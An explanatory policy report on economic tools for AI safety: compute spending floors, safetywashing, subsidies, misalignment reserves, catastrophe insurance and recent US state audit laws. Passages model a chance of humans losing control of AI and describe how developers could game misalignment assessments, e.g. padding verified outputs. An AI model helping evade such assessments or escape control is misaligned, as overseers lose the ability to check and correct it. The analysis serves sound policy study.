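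Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. This training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model a better product by teaching it to follow ordinary instructions. A developer could report the whole cost as safety spending without lying.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied the overlap between safety and capability in *Safetywashing*, a term they use for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They combined the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills into a single capability score for each model. This score is the first principal component, the weighted average that captures the most variation between models. They then calculated how closely results on each of a range of safety tests correlated with the capability score.

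More capable models tended to score better on some safety tests and worse on others. The correlation between capability and safety score was about 0.8 for ETHICS, which asks a model to make moral judgements, and about the same for TruthfulQA, which checks whether it repeats common misconceptions. A developer could expect a better score on either test just from building a more powerful model. The correlation was about −0.5 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text-based games, and close to −0.9 for a test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons.

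Safety research can be useful even when its results correlate highly with general capability. People are safer with a model that doesn't repeat medical myths, whatever the reason for the improvement. But if developers would have made that improvement anyway to sell a better product, a spending floor that counts it adds nothing. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on goals they can separate from general capability. A regulator could apply the same test and exclude work whose results correlate too closely with capability, but this would exclude some useful work that also improves products.

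The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because most research involves both and developers know far more about it than an outsider does. It proposes that developers publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code from all the compute that counts towards the required minimum. An auditor would then mainly check that the work had been published. A developer that used this compute for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

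Publication weakens the incentive to relabel capability work as safety work but does not remove it. Suppose a capability project uses $10m of compute and would be worth $15m to a developer that kept the results secret, but only $3m if competitors could use them too. No developer would choose to spend $10m on the project and publish the results. But if a spending floor requires the developer to spend the $10m anyway, and the best safety project is worth only $2m to it, it will choose the capability project.

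Requiring developers to publish everything could also make safety research less relevant. The AI Futures Project expects that developers would avoid using their most advanced methods in experiments if they had to reveal them, so researchers might study systems unlike the ones people use. It suggests letting outside auditors with access to the full records decide what a developer may withhold. It would also start the required safety share at 5%, which is low enough to do little damage if all of it went to capability work. The share would rise only if the rules seemed to be producing real safety research.

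Even then, the paper's model of its full proposal assumes that the 25% of compute for safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent openly on capability research. Since only 5% would officially go to capabilities, this leakage would double the effective amount.

Alternatively, the AI Futures Project suggests a spending floor with no publication requirement. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research, estimate how much the developer stood to gain from anything it learned about capabilities, and adjust the floor accordingly. This would protect trade secrets, but auditors would again have to make the judgements that publication was supposed to spare them.

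### The case for a floor

The strongest economic reason for a spending floor is that one developer's safety research also helps its competitors. Suppose a method for detecting when an AI model is deceiving its users would cost $10m to develop and be worth $8m to each of five developers. Together they would gain $40m, but none of them will pay for the research alone. A floor makes all five spend something on such research, and a duty to publish lets each of them use what the others find.

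Liability or an insurance premium can address harm to outsiders by making a developer pay for its own risk. But even a developer that paid for all the harm it caused would ignore the benefit of its research to the other four developers.

A spending floor also works for disasters too rare to show up in a developer's record, because a regulator can count chips and hours without waiting for one to happen. Gan notes that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or using it to answer users' questions, although distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder.

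Developers don't yet keep the records that even a simple count would need. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but it based this on best-effort labels for a single week in 2026, and it manages its chips as one pool. Whether a company meets a spending floor also depends on which total is used. If research used half of a company's compute, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the whole, so the company would meet a 5% floor on research compute but not on total compute.

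The choice between a spending floor and a rule based on risk depends partly on how much people trust measurements of risk. The AI Futures Project itself would ideally limit the risk that each company creates, perhaps to a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by several independent assessors. A company could then stay within its limit by switching to a safer but ten times less efficient algorithm, whereas a spending floor would give it no credit for the switch.

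But the estimates would be subjective. Companies would press the assessors for low ones, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A minimum share of compute applies to everyone equally and is much easier to check, so it may be the better rule until assessors have earned some trust.

### Subsidies for compute

Governments could try to get more safety research by making compute cheaper instead of requiring developers to spend more. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines this approach with a model in which several developers race to build a dangerous technology. Each developer divides its spending between safety, which makes a disaster less likely, and performance, which helps it beat the others. Jensen and colleagues use a computer to find the point at which no developer would want to change its spending.

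Cheaper compute can make a disaster more likely. When developers are all alike, this happens if extra resources improve performance faster than they improve safety. In that case, a higher price for compute makes everyone safer, and a general subsidy makes everyone less safe.

Subsidising only one developer has more varied effects. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because a developer far ahead of its rivals can be careful without losing its lead. Subsidising a developer that worries much more about safety than its rivals usually works too, but if it worries only somewhat more, the subsidy often increases the danger. A government would struggle to tell these two cases apart, since every developer that wants the subsidy will say it worries a lot about safety.

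These results come from a model in which the subsidy pays for any kind of compute. A government could instead pay only for compute used for safety research, which would avoid making the race itself cheaper. It would then have to decide what counts as safety research, as it would with a spending floor.

### Who gives up the compute, and when

If a company has a fixed number of chips, more safety research means less of something else. Gan models a developer that starts out using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Gan assumes that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI on the way. These last figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan also tries a 25% chance,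 so the results depend on the assumptions and are not forecasts.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. In the model, a developer that gives a share s of its compute to safety learns at a rate proportional to

½ + ½·√(s/0.05)

At the starting share of 5%, half of the learning needs no special compute and the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Raising it from 5% to 25%, the AI Futures Project's eventual floor, speeds up learning by about 62%.

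The extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers longer to learn before each dangerous step, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when capability research ends. The better source depends largely on how much of that freed compute customers could use. In Gan's main case, the extra compute should come only from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute after the research ends. Below that figure, it should come from both.

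The answer also depends on how the company uses its chips today. If capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, a small cut to it causes little delay, and the company gives up less by taking safety compute from research than from customers, however much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at such a company should come from capability research, but acknowledges that the 73% includes free users and the company's own internal use.

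Safety spending lowers risk more when it comes early. Suppose the regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. A constant safety share of 14.8%, with customers bearing the loss, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. If the developer instead puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and lowers the share to 5% by the halfway point in capability, the chance falls to 51.0% with the same loss to customers. Early spending works better because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and because compute is less valuable to customers while models are weaker.

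This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's advice to start with a low floor and raise it once the rules work. A regulator could follow both only by running the trial at 5% before the dangerous period begins.

Gan also examines what happens if the regulator must set the shares without knowing how productive safety research will be. In the ten versions of the model in which safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher under the fixed rule than under one chosen with full knowledge. When safety work does advance capabilities, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Customers then lose less from the rule than the regulator expected, so a regulator who had known about this spillover would have required more safety research.

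All these calculations assume that the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and enforce the split. If relabelling were as common as Chen and colleagues found in China, a developer that reported a safety share of 14.8% would use only 11.2% of its compute for real safety research. By Gan's formula, learning would then be 25% faster than at the starting share, instead of 36%. The mislabelled 3.6% of compute would go to capability research, so the dangerous steps would come sooner and safety researchers would have less time to prepare for them.

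## Reserve, insurance and audit duties for AI developers

A spending floor works only if the regulator can tell which research makes AI safer. A government could instead require developers to hold money in reserve, buy insurance or hire outside auditors, and charge each developer according to its risk. Reserves and compulsory insurance are still proposals. American states have so far passed laws on auditing, publishing safety plans and reporting incidents.

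### A reserve that rises with risk

In 2026 a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI sketched a reserve modelled on bank capital. A developer would set aside a share of its token revenue, which is what customers pay for the text its models read and write. The share would rise with the risk that its models are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims nobody intended. The author's percentages are only illustrative.

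| Tier | Typical model | Share of token revenue | Reserve on $10bn of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Narrow task, over 80% of outputs formally verified | 1–3% | $100m–$300m |
| Middle | General model that has passed standard tests and outside attacks | 5–10% | $500m–$1bn |
| Top | Highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $2bn–$3.5bn or more |

A developer with $10bn of token revenue that moves from the top tier to the middle one would free $1bn if its reserve requirement fell from 20% of that revenue to 10%, and $3bn if it fell from 35% to 5%. If capital costs 10% a year, as in the earlier examples, the move would save $100m to $300m a year. The savings would begin as soon as an assessor reclassified the model, even if the developer's loss record had not improved.

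If an improvement leaves a model in the same tier, the developer saves only as much as the assessor's range allows. A developer in the top tier could save as much as $150m a year if its rate fell from 35% to 20%, but the sketch includes no method for choosing a rate within the range. If the rate were the same for every model in a tier, the developer would save nothing until its model reached the next tier.

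The savings also depend on what counts as a reserve. Bank capital is shareholders' money, which the bank can lend out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. Requiring them to have $3.5bn of shareholders' money would therefore change nothing. The reserve would have to be separate money in safe investments. If those earned 4% a year, each dollar would cost the developer 6 cents instead of 10, and moving down a tier would save $60m to $180m.

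Revenue is an awkward base for the charge. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, but one has $10bn of revenue and the other $1bn, and a safety programme that would move either of them to the middle tier costs $50m a year. The larger developer would save at least $100m and the smaller one at most $30m, so only the larger one would buy the programme. A model used only inside the company brings in no token revenue, so the formula would require no reserve for it, however dangerous it was.

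The tiers also mix safety with capability. A developer could reach the bottom tier by selling a narrow model that can do little harm, which does reduce risk. But a developer selling a general model can't reach that tier, even if it makes the model much safer than its competitors'.

### Who would measure misalignment

The sketch proposes that independent researchers make the assessments, because a developer's own alignment researchers are paid partly in its shares. The assessors would combine mathematical proofs about a model's outputs with behavioural tests, deliberate attacks by outsiders and information about how the model works. The author accepts that proofs alone can't establish that a model is aligned.

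Some of these measures would be easy to game. Suppose a model produces 100m outputs a day, and software can prove 60m of them correct. If the developer adds slightly more than 100m simple arithmetic answers, the verified share rises from 60% to over 80%, the threshold for the bottom tier, even though the same 40m outputs remain unverified.

With so much money at stake, the assessor would have to be even better than the bank inspector in the earlier example. If moving to the middle tier saves a developer $100m a year, and a real safety programme costs $80m while an imitation costs $5m, the developer makes more from the imitation unless the assessor catches over three-quarters of imitations.

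The assessor's scores would also be hard to check. Behn and colleagues could compare German banks' low estimates of default with the number of borrowers who defaulted. Misaligned models have not caused a series of catastrophes that could be used to check a score in the same way. Assessors could learn from smaller incidents, but a model's record on these may be a poor guide to how it would behave when it could do much more damage.

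A reader of the proposal objected that banks hold capital because they can cause direct financial losses, whereas people who worry about misalignment mostly fear extinction or the loss of livelihoods. The author agreed that these harms matter more than financial ones, but replied that money is a tangible lever and probably the only one policymakers have.

The objection is right about compensation, since a $3.5bn reserve would cover less than a fifth of a $20bn disaster and would be useless after an extinction. But the reserve could still change what developers do beforehand, because a developer in a lower tier saves money whether or not the reserve is ever paid out. This only works if the assessor can tell a safer model from a more dangerous one. The proposal, a short sketch by one author, leaves that problem mostly unsolved.

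The author prefers a reserve to insurance partly because insurers would need a market where they could pass on the risk of misalignment, and it isn't clear who would take it on.

### What insurers covered in 2025

AI developers and their customers already had some insurance in 2025. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, says several existing types of policy might cover harm caused by an AI system. For example, a general liability policy might pay if an AI agent built into a physical product injured someone, and some cyber policies might pay if a carelessly built agent made a data breach worse.

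Few of these policies mentioned AI, but insurance brokers expected them to cover most or all of the kinds of harm AI had caused so far, such as false statements and copyright violations. Courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour. Insurers had begun to respond by adding AI exclusions, and Verisk, which supplies insurers with standard policy wording, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI.

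Trout concludes that the economy was largely uninsured against catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Existing policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also capped what the insurer would pay for any single error, however many people sued over it.

Cover for such harm would have been expensive. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might have offered up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout, or $18m to $30m a year for a $300m policy. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the maximum payout. Trout expected that no insurer would offer cover much above $500m.

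### When insurance would make a developer safer

Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. To work out when this happens, Trout examines whether developers take too little care to begin with and, if so, whether the insurer has the means and motive to correct that.

The standard explanation for why companies take too little care is that they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, but this doesn't fit the largest AI companies well. Trout asks which developers could survive a liability of $20bn, roughly the most that private insurers could cover for one company. He judges that Alphabet and the other technology giants clearly could, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain because their survival depended on whether investors would put in more money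 after a disaster. These judgements use figures from the first half of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become much larger since.

Trout therefore puts more weight on other problems. Developers are racing for market share. Each pays for its own safety research, while its competitors share the benefit. One developer's accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

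The last of these can make insurance useful even for a developer that could pay for a disaster itself. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of a $20bn disaster, and a control that costs $15m a year would halve that chance. The control would reduce expected harm by $100m a year, so it is well worth buying. But the founders believe the chance is only 0.1%, so they expect the control to save them $10m a year and don't buy it.

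Now suppose the developer must insure the first $2bn of its liability, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the claims it expects. If the insurer knows the true chance, the control lowers the premium by $10m a year. The founders still think the control would save them another $9m on the $18bn they have not insured. That makes the total saving $19m, so they buy the control.

Insurance gives the founders more reason to buy the control only if the insurer notices it and lowers the premium. If the premium depends only on the company's size, the control doesn't lower it, and the founders count only the $9m. They then have slightly less reason to buy the control than they would without insurance.

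Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout cites, doubt that insurers could base premiums on an individual AI company's technology, because insurers have struggled to do this for cyber risk. Schwarcz and Wolff expect premiums to depend on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the sectors that use its products. Trout concedes much of this but offers two replies. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that doesn't adopt particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use more than a password to log in. And even a premium based only on size makes it more expensive to sell a dangerous technology quickly and widely, which matters if developers are expanding too fast.

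The second reply is a weaker argument about safety work than it seems, because a charge on size discourages growth by careful and careless developers alike, much as the business indicator does for banks.

### What nuclear power and other precedents suggest

Private insurers refused to cover nuclear power plants until the US government pressed them to do so. They formed American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the coverage that plant operators must buy. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium according to an engineering rating from the inspection. An operator could therefore lower this premium by running its plant better, but not the fee for the government's part of the scheme.

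Trout uses this and other cases to identify several conditions that encourage insurers to prevent losses. Insurers work harder at prevention when they have a few large policies than when they have many small ones, and industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100m get much more attention than smaller ones. A specialised insurer learns more about its customers' business than a general one. An insurer without competitors keeps more of the benefit when it makes its customers safer.

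The effect of insurance also depends on the type of harm. In the studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful and at best helped a little, whereas cover for severe accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm. One possible reason is that a large claim threatens an insurer's survival, so insurers can't wait for claims before working out what to charge.

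A national compensation fund with a flat fee is at the other extreme. American oil companies pay a fixed tax on each barrel into a fund for oil spills. The tax doesn't reward companies for being careful, and neither did the state funds for fuel tanks.

Trout also examines how well insurers have priced catastrophes. Nuclear cover has been profitable and stable, as has life insurance against pandemics. But insurers were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for the claims from businesses that closed during the Covid-19 lockdowns. Trout argues that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they know it exists, even if they are unsure how likely it is, but badly when they haven't thought of it. An insurance mandate could therefore require insurers to search systematically for new threats.

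The nuclear record is weaker evidence of accurate pricing than it seems, because an insurer that covers a very rare disaster profits in almost every year, even if it charges a tenth of the right premium. The better evidence is that insurers' engineers inspect plants and operators pay for the problems they find. But those engineers study a technology that changes slowly and whose main ways of failing are well known. An AI insurer would have to inspect new models every few months, and Trout acknowledges that rapid technical change makes it hard to predict which precautions will be worth their cost.

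### Compulsory cover and a mutual insurer

Trout doesn't expect developers to buy catastrophe cover voluntarily, or insurers to offer enough of it, and so proposes a mandate. Whether the mandate achieves anything could depend on its details.

| | A mandate that would do little | The mandate Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
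| Harms covered | Mostly small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for them |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Who may insure | Anyone, including a developer's own subsidiary | Outside insurers with strong credit ratings |

Large companies often own a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. If the law allowed a technology giant to meet an insurance mandate this way, it could pay the premium to its own subsidiary. It would have no outside insurer's price to learn from, and taking more care would save it only what it would have saved without the mandate.

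Under the preferred mandate, $2bn of cover would cost $120m–200m a year, at 6–10% of the maximum payout, and ordinary insurers might not sell that much cover at any price. Trout suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers didn't form one, the government could force insurance companies to cover the risk jointly.

A mutual has a reason to pay for research that none of its members would fund alone. In the previous section's example, a method for detecting deception costs $10m and is worth $8m to each of five developers. If the $8m consists of lower expected claims, a mutual that insures all five would spend $10m to reduce its expected claims by $40m. The members would pay $2m each and share the saving through lower premiums or refunds. Nuclear operators formed a mutual of this kind, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and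 Trout reports that most of the best-known cases of insurers reducing harm involve mutuals. AI developers could also lend engineers to their mutual, giving it expertise that outsiders lack.

Shared ownership of a mutual insurer can weaken a developer's incentive to reduce risk. If five equal members pay the same premium, a developer that reduces its expected claims by $10m saves only $2m, and its competitors get the rest. To correct this, the mutual would have to charge riskier members more, so competitors would have to agree on which of them is the most dangerous. Trout argues that members can monitor one another more effectively than an outside insurer can. But members also share an interest in keeping premiums low, so Trout wants the insurer to have a strong credit rating that it would lose if it charged too little.

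Liability law also affects the insurer's incentives. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge whether a developer was careful enough by comparing it with the rest of the industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can keep claims down by keeping the usual standard low. It would help the worst developers catch up, but might not want to pay for research that raised the standard for everyone. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

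If insurers refused to sell the required cover, the mandate would stop AI development, and Trout regards that as a failure. A mandate might also give governments an excuse not to build their own expertise.

Even a well-designed mandate rewards safety only up to the amount insured. In the earlier example, a control that halves a 1% annual chance of a $20bn disaster reduces expected harm by $100m a year but reduces expected claims on a $2bn policy by only $10m. A developer that could pay the other $18bn itself still has a reason to prevent the disaster. For a developer that would immediately go bankrupt, the lower premium might be almost the whole reward, and it would be only about a tenth of what the control is worth to everyone.

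### What the new laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to large developers of the most advanced models. Each requires a developer to have a safety plan, known as a framework, to report incidents and to publish reports on its models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California passed two more laws, both about auditors, in September 2026.

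| Law | Main duties | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers publish and follow a framework and report incidents | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, including for models used only inside the company | Every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state designates expert organisations to assess AI risks | Voluntary |
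| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register and follow rules on independence | Sets rules for auditors |

According to the law firms and legislative summaries, none of these duties shrinks when a developer makes its models safer. A developer could escape the first three laws by becoming smaller or building less advanced models. If it finds a much better safeguard, it describes it in its framework and keeps filing the same reports.

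Illinois imposes the most extensive duties. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and annual audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework must cover catastrophic risk assessment, measures against those risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and outside evaluations. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill as the legislature passed it, also lists fees, whistleblower protections and civil penalties. The summary mentions no lower fee or less frequent audit for a developer that reduces its risk.

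The auditors check whether the developer complies with the law. A developer with an excellent safeguard and one with a barely adequate safeguard can both pass, and both face the same audit the following year. The penalties are for violations, so a developer that already complies can't reduce them by becoming safer. The law also gives victims no new right to sue, so it doesn't directly make a developer pay for more of the harm it causes.

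Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks can discourage ambitious promises. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they write. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for three months and another promises one month. If both test a model for two months, only the first has broken its promise, and its lawyers will probably recommend a vaguer framework next time. Publishing the frameworks encourages more ambitious promises, because customers and critics can see which developer promised less.

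These laws can still reduce harm. A developer that had no plan for a stolen model must now write one, and an employee who reports that the company is ignoring the plan has some protection. Incident reports can alert regulators to a new danger before it causes a disaster. In Illinois, the audits could also give insurers some of the information they need to charge careful developers less. Insurers would then reward better safeguards, though complying with the audit law would remain a fixed cost.

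The risk-reduction duty in the European Union's AI Act is stronger than a duty to publish a plan, and it can force a developer to buy a safeguard it otherwise wouldn't. But once a developer has done enough to comply, the duty gives it no further reason to improve.

### Whether an audit should protect a developer in court

California considered giving developers a much larger reward for passing an outside assessment. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the bill as giving civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a state-approved private body had certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one draft would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. The legislature later dropped the presumption.

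The final law gives an audit much less weight. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces its text, under which a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. Developers don't have to be audited, and the office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

Deciding how much protection an audit should give is difficult. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that would make it pay $1bn in damages, so its expected liability is $10m a year. An audit costs $2m. A control that the auditor doesn't require costs $3m and would halve the chance of the accident.

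| Effect of the audit in court | Expected liability | Gain from the audit | Value of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | $10m | – | $5m |
| Counts as evidence and cuts liability by a tenth | $9m | −$1m | $4.5m |
| Creates a presumption and cuts liability by half | $5m | +$3m | $2.5m |
| Gives immunity | $0 | +$8m | $0 |

With immunity, the developer pays for the audit and then has no reason to buy the control. The presumption has the same result here, because the control now saves less than it costs. If the audit counts only as evidence, the developer still buys the control but doesn't pay for the audit.

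Giving audited developers immunity from liability would work well if auditors required every control worth having. The state would then be relying on auditors to know which controls those are, just as it relies on regulators when they write a detailed rulebook. Because AI changes so fast, it seems safer to leave developers liable for what auditors miss. But without immunity, few developers may join a voluntary system.

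A thorough audit could also hurt the developer that commissions it, because a victim's lawyers might obtain the findings and use them as evidence that the developer knew about a weakness. ANZ and Westpac faced a similar problem when their honest self-assessments led to higher capital requirements.

One draft of SB 813 might have rewarded developers for going beyond the legal minimum. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, that draft covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of compliance with state law. The final text defines a covered audit only by the controls a developer needs to comply with the law. An approved organisation must have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, so it could still offer a stricter assessment, but the law gives developers no separate benefit for passing one.

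### Keeping the auditors independent

A developer that pays for its own audit may prefer a lenient auditor. Under SB 813, an approved organisation can charge the developer a normal market rate, but its fee can't depend on the result and the developer can't control it. By the start of 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency has to write approval criteria and procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its findings or has a conflict of interest.

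AB 1405 applies to AI auditors more generally (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). By January 2029 the same agency must set up a public register, and from then on only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law. An auditor can't negotiate for a job with a company it is auditing, or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would impair its independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register.

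An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a company in the 12 months before or after auditing it. The final version is weaker and lets an auditor take a job with the company once the audit is over, although the general rule on conflicts of interest may still prohibit the worst cases.

Under both laws, an auditor still wants to be hired again, which was also a concern with Promontory's reviews in Australia. An auditor removed from the register would lose all its clients, and that threat could outweigh the wish to be rehired, but only if the agency is likely to discover a lenient audit. If the danger rarely materialises, the agency might never discover it.

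Illinois developers must start their audits in 2028. California will only just have finished its criteria for approving expert organisations by then, and its register of auditors is not due until a year later.

### Audits, fines and subsidies in a model

A regulator can require a minimum level of safety, fine companies for accidents or subsidise safety work, and whether it should do any of these depends partly on how companies respond. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. The developer can train the model to be safer, and each company can add further safety training for its own version. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the company that uses it pays the fine or loses customers.

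Each company goes on adding safety training until the total, including what the developer's training contributes, reaches

(β·b·A ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b reflects how costly accidents are to the company, λ is the price of a unit of safety training, and A measures how much the company's profit falls when its costs rise. The exponent β describes how quickly accidents become rarer with more training.

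If β is 1, total safety training grows with the square root of b/λ. A fine that doubles b raises safety training by about 41% and reduces accidents by about 29%. A subsidy that halves the price of training has the same effect on safety. The fine lowers the companies' profits, which may lead some of them to stop using AI, while the subsidy requires public money.

Suppose companies would choose 100 units of safety training without any rule. A minimum standard of 90 units would change nothing, while a standard of 120 would add 20 units but give companies no reason to do more. A fine for each accident would still reward the 121st unit by reducing expected fines, even if the saving is less than the unit's cost.

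In the model, an audit of the developer could also leave the final product no safer. Suppose the developer's training contributes 40 of the 100 units and each company adds 60. If a regulator makes the developer raise its contribution to 70, each company cuts its training to 30, and the total is still 100. The rule may save money, because the developer does once what every company would otherwise do separately. But the product becomes safer only if the rule raises the developer's contribution above 100.

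Without a rule, the developer tends to do too little safety training, because the training benefits every company that uses the model but the developer recovers only part of that value through the fees it negotiates with them. The tiered reserve proposal suggests that regulators might charge the companies that use AI, so that developers would have to compete on safety. In Tsoy's model this works only partly, because the developer still recovers only part of the value. A subsidy to the developer could fill the gap, but it raises the total amount of safety training only if the companies have stopped adding their own. Otherwise a subsidy to the companies is more effective.

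These results assume that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly and that accidents are common enough to fall predictably as training increases. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency can learn from its fines how often its chatbot misleads customers, but a developer's first fine for a disaster may bankrupt it.
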